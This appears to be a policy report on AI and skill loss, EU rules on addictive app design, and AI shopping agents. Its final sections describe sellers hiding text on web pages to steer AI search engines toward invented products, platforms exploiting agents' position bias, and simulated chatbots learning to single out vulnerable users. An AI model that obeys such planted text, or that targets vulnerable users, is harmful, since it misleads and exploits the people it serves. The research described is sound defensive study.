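Students who skip practice fail to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they had. The best-known evidence of loss comes from a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19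 doctors, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

### Are whole populations getting worse?

A widespread decline in reasoning might show up in national test scores. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests adults' literacy and numeracy in its Survey of Adult Skills. In the round published in 2024, literacy had clearly improved over about a decade only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or declined in other countries. Numeracy results were better, with several countries improving.

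The OECD collected these results in 2022 and 2023, so chatbots can't have had much effect on them. Smartphones and social media spread during the decade, but populations also grew older, migration changed who took the test, and the pandemic disrupted education and work. It is impossible to tell from average scores alone how much each of these contributed to the fall. The difference between the literacy and numeracy results is also hard to explain if phones have weakened thinking in general, though it could fit a decline in reading long texts.

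Some declines in intelligence scores began too early for social media or smartphones to explain. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts peaked with men born in the mid-1970s, who took the test in the early 1990s. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, which suggests that something in the environment changed.

### Is competition to blame?

To show that competition is to blame, researchers would need evidence that it changed a product, that the change altered how people used the product, and that this use weakened their reasoning. They have studied some of these steps separately, but the experiments above compare people with and without a product rather than markets with more and less competition. Researchers have not even measured how a new rival affects a product's addictiveness.

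The effect would also be hard to detect. Castelo and colleagues cut participants' phone use by about 150 minutes a day and improved their attention by 0.23 standard deviations. If a new rival added 15 minutes of daily use and the harm were proportional, attention would fall by about 0.023 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 30,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

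Homework help may be a better place to look. A company could offer a tutor that gives only hints, but a student with an assignment due at midnight can switch to a rival that gives the answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when asking for help had less of a downside, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Companies that compete to make their chatbots quick and obliging might therefore reduce learning, even if nobody wants that.

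Competition isn't the only possible explanation. Schools reward high homework marks, which gives students a reason to outsource the work however competitive the market is, and a monopolist might offer instant answers too. Competition could also reward good teaching, since parents and schools may pay for a tutor that teaches well. To test the effect of competition, researchers could randomly give students a chatbot that answers or one that hints, count how many leave each for a rival, and examine all the students some months later.

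### When handing over the thinking makes sense

*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, cites the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that humans have long been "hybrid thinking systems" that combine brains with tools, though the paper is more pessimistic than he is. Clark gives the example of the board game Go, whose human players did not just copy the moves of AI programs but became more inventive after the programs revealed new strategies.

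Losing a skill matters less if the tool that replaces it is always available and reliable, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that this argument fails where the tool is weakest or absent. A driver without satellite navigation may lose twenty minutes, but a programmer who can't read code may not notice that the AI has written bad code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors.

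People also put in more effort when the stakes are higher, but the extra effort doesn't always improve accuracy. In Enke and colleagues' experiment in Nairobi, the large bonus measurably improved accuracy only on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the type Shaw and Nave used. Rewards may therefore protect people less from bad advice on other kinds of problem.

Experience can protect people too. Google's users learned to ignore poor adverts, and the students in the trivia game gradually trusted the lying assistant less. Both groups could see that the adverts or the assistant had let them down. People are less likely to adapt to a chatbot that flatters them, because many of those who received flattering advice thought it was objective.

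### The cost of staying alert

When people do adapt, exploitation may make them think more. They read the small print, compare reviews to spot fakes, and look for the pale link that declines an offer. This protects their money but takes time and attention, as in Balzer and Young's model, where borrowers pay to become sophisticated.

If each of the phone company's 100,000 customers started checking the bill for ten minutes a month, it would take them about 16,700 hours a month in total. Hidden charges might disappear and the customers might get better at arithmetic, but the checking would be unnecessary if the company were honest.

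## What protects people, and does it work?

Customers can look for hidden charges themselves or use software to find them, or a government can ban them. Bans are easiest to write for pages that hide a price. The European Union is now also trying to regulate feeds that people find hard to stop scrolling.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the law it later applied to Meta's scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, and argues that these features keep rewarding people with new videos and put them into "autopilot mode". *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published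 on 10 July, lists the same four features.

Both cases rest on two articles of the Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission therefore has to prove only that the company studied the risk badly or did too little about it, not that autoplay harmed any particular user. It says both companies disregarded how much time minors spent on their apps at night, and that TikTok also disregarded how often people opened the app.

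TikTok and Meta already offer tools for limiting screen time. The European Commission considers them ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and it says parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system less focused on engagement. Its suggestions for TikTok are similar, and include breaks during the night.

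A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Meta also disagreed, and said the Commission had not accurately accounted for the company's steps to protect teenagers (BHRRC, *Meta found to breach EU laws with ‘addictive’ Instagram, Facebook designs*, 2026).

The European Commission has since added to the TikTok case. It issued further preliminary findings in July about the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 6 November, it preliminarily found the "For You" feed in breach over how it shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to users who watch a few (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials described this as the first time EU regulators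 had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

These findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) notes that the Commission's case against X took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, the first TikTok decision would come in July 2027 and the Meta decision in December 2027, with appeals to follow. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that could be about $11 billion, based on the turnover of up to $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

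Verfassungsblog also doubts that the findings would survive in court. The Act never mentions autoplay or infinite scroll, and a company could hardly have inferred from a duty to reduce "systemic risks" that it had to switch them off by default. The Commission could have published guidelines first, as it did for the protection of minors. Verfassungsblog accepts that compulsive use is a real harm but objects to the legal route. It suspects that the Commission mainly wants leverage, since a company might redesign its app to avoid years of litigation. That could help users sooner than a judgment would.

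American courts have also dealt with addictive design. TikTok settled one case, according to a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker. Verfassungsblog wrote in July that US courts had just found Meta and TikTok liable, but only in passing and without naming the cases. A settlement is not a finding of liability, so the claim about TikTok must refer to a different case or be mistaken.

### How hard is manipulation to prove?

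Article 25 of the Digital Services Act more directly bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out two gaps. The ban covers only online platforms, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary web shop that sells its own goods. It also leaves out practices already covered by the EU's older consumer and data protection laws.

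Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a range of practices, two of which matter here. One is the use of systems that rely on subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and the other is the use of systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. To prove the first, a regulator has to establish that

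1. the system used such a technique,
2. the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision,
3. they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
4. this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to software that found a weakness by trial and error, although under the Act's preamble nobody needs to have intended the harm. The fourth step would exclude many small tricks, such as the hidden charge on the phone bill, which does little harm to any one customer. But harm to groups also counts under the Act, so a regulator could try adding up the losses.

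An A/B test can settle the third step for a group of people but not for an individual. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 11.3% of people accepted an offer with plain buttons and 25.8% accepted it under mild pressure. So about 145 of every 258 people who accepted under pressure would have declined with plain buttons, but nobody can tell which ones. In a real case, the company usually holds the data, and a feed has no obvious equivalent of plain buttons for comparison.

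### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would make some of this easier. It would replace a 2005 directive, which each country had to write into its own law, with a single regulation for all 27 EU countries. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

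The proposal covers practices both online and offline. These are its main rules on digital design, as described by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog and by Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*:

- No trader could use an interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Ten dark patterns, including false claims of low stock and boxes ticked in advance, would be illegal in all circumstances.
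- Adults could switch off features that encourage compulsive use.
- A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively accepted, and cancelling online would take a few clicks. Amazon accepted similar terms for Prime in its American settlement.
- The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

The list of ten banned patterns would make violations much easier to prove, because a regulator would only have to show that a page used one of them. A company that tests hundreds of pages may still find a trick that isn't on the list, but the general ban would apply to it, and the Commission could add new patterns without a new law.

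Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list. They also note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore cover an app that takes up people's time, even if they spend no money on it.

The proposal's protection of vulnerable people is weaker than it first appears. It would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm consumers whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors or vulnerable, but traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, chatbots learned to single out the vulnerable 2% of users without being told to look for them. If pricing software did the same, the company could say it did not know which customers were vulnerable. According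 to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal also leaves out a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which was the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment.

### An off switch or off by default?

Under Article 17 of the proposal, companies would mostly have to let people switch off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (rewards for using an app every day). The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet four months earlier, it had told Meta to disable two of the same features by default.

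Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants the stronger rule. She reports that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. This is weak evidence of what the wider public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice difficult and people blamed the law. To prevent this, Article 29 of the proposal would ban interface designs that undermine compliance.

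Evidence suggests off switches can work for people who use them. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, people with a tool for setting time limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. But researchers had recruited those people and given them the tool. If only a tenth of ordinary users turned on something similar, and it worked as well for them, total use would fall by about 1.6%. Turning the features off by default would probably affect far more people, because most keep the settings they are given. It is uncertain how much less they would scroll, and some might turn everything back on.

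The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed law could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly 30 euros for each person in the EU, or about a minute a day if all the harm were lost time valued at 5 euros an hour. The figure is a forecast that depends heavily on how one values an hour of scrolling.

Measured effects are easier to find for prices than for feeds. StubHub visitors who saw the full price from the start spent less, which is direct evidence of what a rule against late fees would change. This result doesn't fully predict the effect of a general rule, because people choosing between sites would then see full prices on all of them.

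### Paternalism, free expression and cost

Many people enjoy autoplay, and a regulator who turns it off overrules how they use the app. This objection is weaker against turning autoplay off by default than against banning it, because people who like it can turn it back on in a few seconds, and the default may spare others an evening of unwanted watching. The objection is stronger against requiring a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system, because no ranking is neutral and the regulator would have to judge which alternative is good enough. Ranking by what users say they want would leave more of that judgement to them.

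In the United States, rules about feeds also raise free speech questions. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A rule about autoplay seems easier to defend, since it applies whatever the video is about. A rule based on the finding about "rabbit holes" would come closer to regulating content. A feed that showed fewer videos about sadness might help some depressed people, but it could also hide videos that others find comforting.

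Companies also object to the cost of new rules. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing laws already dealt with these harms. That argument is slightly awkward for TikTok because it is fighting the use of an existing law against its own app. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practice has spread anyway.

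### Could an AI agent do the checking?

An AI shopping agent compares products for its user and sometimes buys them. Because it doesn't get tired or bored, it could remove many of the openings that sellers exploit. In the phone-bill example, a customer sensibly ignored her bills because checking one took 3 euros' worth of her time. If an agent could check a bill at a cost of one cent, it would be worth checking every bill, and the largest charge a seller could safely hide would fall from about 3 euros to about one cent.

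But people without agents could end up worse off. In the hotel example, rooms cost $100 to supply and careless guests paid $30 for extras. Suppose 90% of guests have agents that avoid the extras for $1. Hotels can then charge $97 for a room. Guests with agents pay $98 in total, so an honest hotel charging $100 can't attract them. The other 10% pay $127, compared with $115 when half of all guests were careless. Cheap protection for most people can therefore let hotels keep using the trick on the rest.

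An agent may also serve somebody other than its user, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act has rules for this. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that when people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a price limit), or none. The proposal also includes a duty to inform users, which the law professor Christoph Busch says should stop agents from becoming "double agents".

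### When platforms and sellers learn the agent's habits

Even a loyal agent can have biases of its own. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and an agent that shops for everyone. The platform decides how to rank products and which ones get badges such as "Top Pick". Sellers decide how much to pay for a better position and how heavily to tune their descriptions to appeal to the agent. The agent gives each product a score:

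score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

It is more likely, but not certain, to choose products with higher scores. The first position adds 1.30 to the bias term, the second and third add 0.90, and the last adds 0.15. Badges, tuned descriptions and decoys (poor products that make another look good) also add to the bias term.

A simplified version with position effects only shows how much this matters. The best of Affonso's six products has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so it is worth 0.41 to the buyer after paying. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, so the buyer loses 0.12. Feeding the six products through the formula gives these results:

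| | Agent picks the best | Agent picks the worst | Average net benefit to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best products listed first | 32% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Worst products listed first | 10% | 31% | 0.05 |
| Agent ignores position | 17% | 16% | 0.14 |

Like a person who clicks on one of the first three search results, this agent does well as long as whoever made the list was honest. Without its bias toward the top of the list, it would choose almost at random, because it gives so little weight to quality and price. A real agent that judges products better would gain more from ignoring the order.

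In the full simulation, the platform and sellers used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, for 20,000 rounds. They never communicated. Affonso compared the buyer's net benefit in four situations:

| Who learns | Buyer's net benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% better |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% worse |
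| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% worse |

The platform earned money from sellers' payments for position, so it learned to rank by payment. If the two separate effects simply added up, buyers would be 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4% worse off. The actual loss was more than double that. Affonso calls this pattern vertical tacit collusion because the parties are at different levels of the market and have no agreement. Without an agreement, the harm is hard to address with laws against cartels. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because the platform alone caused a 27% loss, and adding sellers who learned raised it to 37%.

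When the platform ranked products by quality, sellers who manipulated the agent helped buyers. Affonso attributes this to better sellers earning more per sale, which let them invest more in their descriptions. But in the paper's profit formula, sellers pay only for their position, not for their descriptions. A simpler explanation is that tuned descriptions worked best near the top of the list, where the quality ranking had put the good products.

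The ranking therefore matters most. In a separate test, Affonso set how much the ranking depended on payment. Sellers' tactics helped buyers even when payment counted for two thirds and quality for one third, but did great harm when the ranking depended only on payment. A rule requiring platforms to give quality some weight might prevent much of this harm, if regulators could check how platforms measured quality.

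Asking people to confirm purchases protected them less. When buyers overruled half of the agent's recommendations, they were still 15.1% worse off than in the honest market.

The agent in these simulations is a formula, not a language model. Affonso set the size of its position bias using a benchmark called ACES, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Magentic Marketplace, another study Affonso cites, found that shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times more advantage than quality did. Leading models have improved greatly since those tests, so today's agents may have weaker or different biases.

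Agents should remain different from people because one agent can shop for millions of them. A trick that fools the agent once can fool it for all those buyers, but its maker can also fix the weakness for everyone at once, which no consumer education campaign can do. For example, an agent could shuffle every list before comparing products. In the simplified market above, this would raise the buyer's benefit from 0.05 to about 0.14 when the platform listed the worst products first, but lower it from 0.22 when the platform was honest.

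### When every seller manipulates the agent

Sellers can also try to influence an agent without the platform's help. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr put hidden text on web pages for invented products to make AI search engines recommend them. They asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between an invented camera and cameras from established brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended the invented camera 34% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it, slightly more often than the real ones.

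With four competing products, each seller gained by manipulating the search engine, whatever the others did. But when several did it, all of them got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested, often refused to recommend anything when it found several manipulated pages. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With invented numbers for two sellers:

| | Other seller is honest | Other seller manipulates |
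|---|---|---|
| **You are honest** | 50 recommendations | 20 recommendations |
| **You manipulate** | 70 recommendations | 30 recommendations |

A seller always gets more recommendations by manipulating the assistant, but if two sellers both do it, each gets 30 instead of the 50 they would get if neither did. Sellers would therefore benefit from a rule against manipulation, much as honest ticket sites would benefit if every site had to show full prices. The search engine's owner also has a reason to stop manipulation, because people won't keep using an assistant that recommends nothing. After Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem, Microsoft said it was building more protection. These results are from early 2024, and companies have since replaced the systems they describe.

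### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main remedies by what they change, how good the evidence is and who pays for them.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Evidence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prices from the start | Every seller's page | Strong: StubHub visitors spent about 21% more when fees came late | Sellers, who lose sales |
| List of banned dark patterns | Every seller's page | Good for some patterns: mild pressure more than doubled acceptance in an experiment | Sellers, and regulators who must keep the list current |
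| Warnings and labels | The user's attention | Weak: a warning and "Sponsored" labels had little clear effect on which books people chose | Users |
| Off switch or time limit | The settings of people who use it | Fair: a limit tool cut use by about 16% among people in a study | Users, who must find it and keep it on |
| Addictive features off by default | Everyone's settings | Indirect: people tend to keep defaults | Platforms, and users who want the features back |
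| Less ranking by engagement | The feed | Mixed: small falls in political hostility, and slightly worse reported experiences on average | Platforms, and some users |
| AI shopping agent | Who does the checking | Early: simulations, and tests of older models | The agent's user, and possibly people without an agent |
| Some weight for quality in rankings | The list an agent sees | Simulation only | Platforms, which earn less from sellers' payments |

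A regulator could get better evidence on feeds by having a platform switch off autoplay for a random million users and leave it on for another million. The platform would then publish how long each group spent on the app and how satisfied they were three months later. Large platforms already run tests like this for their own purposes.
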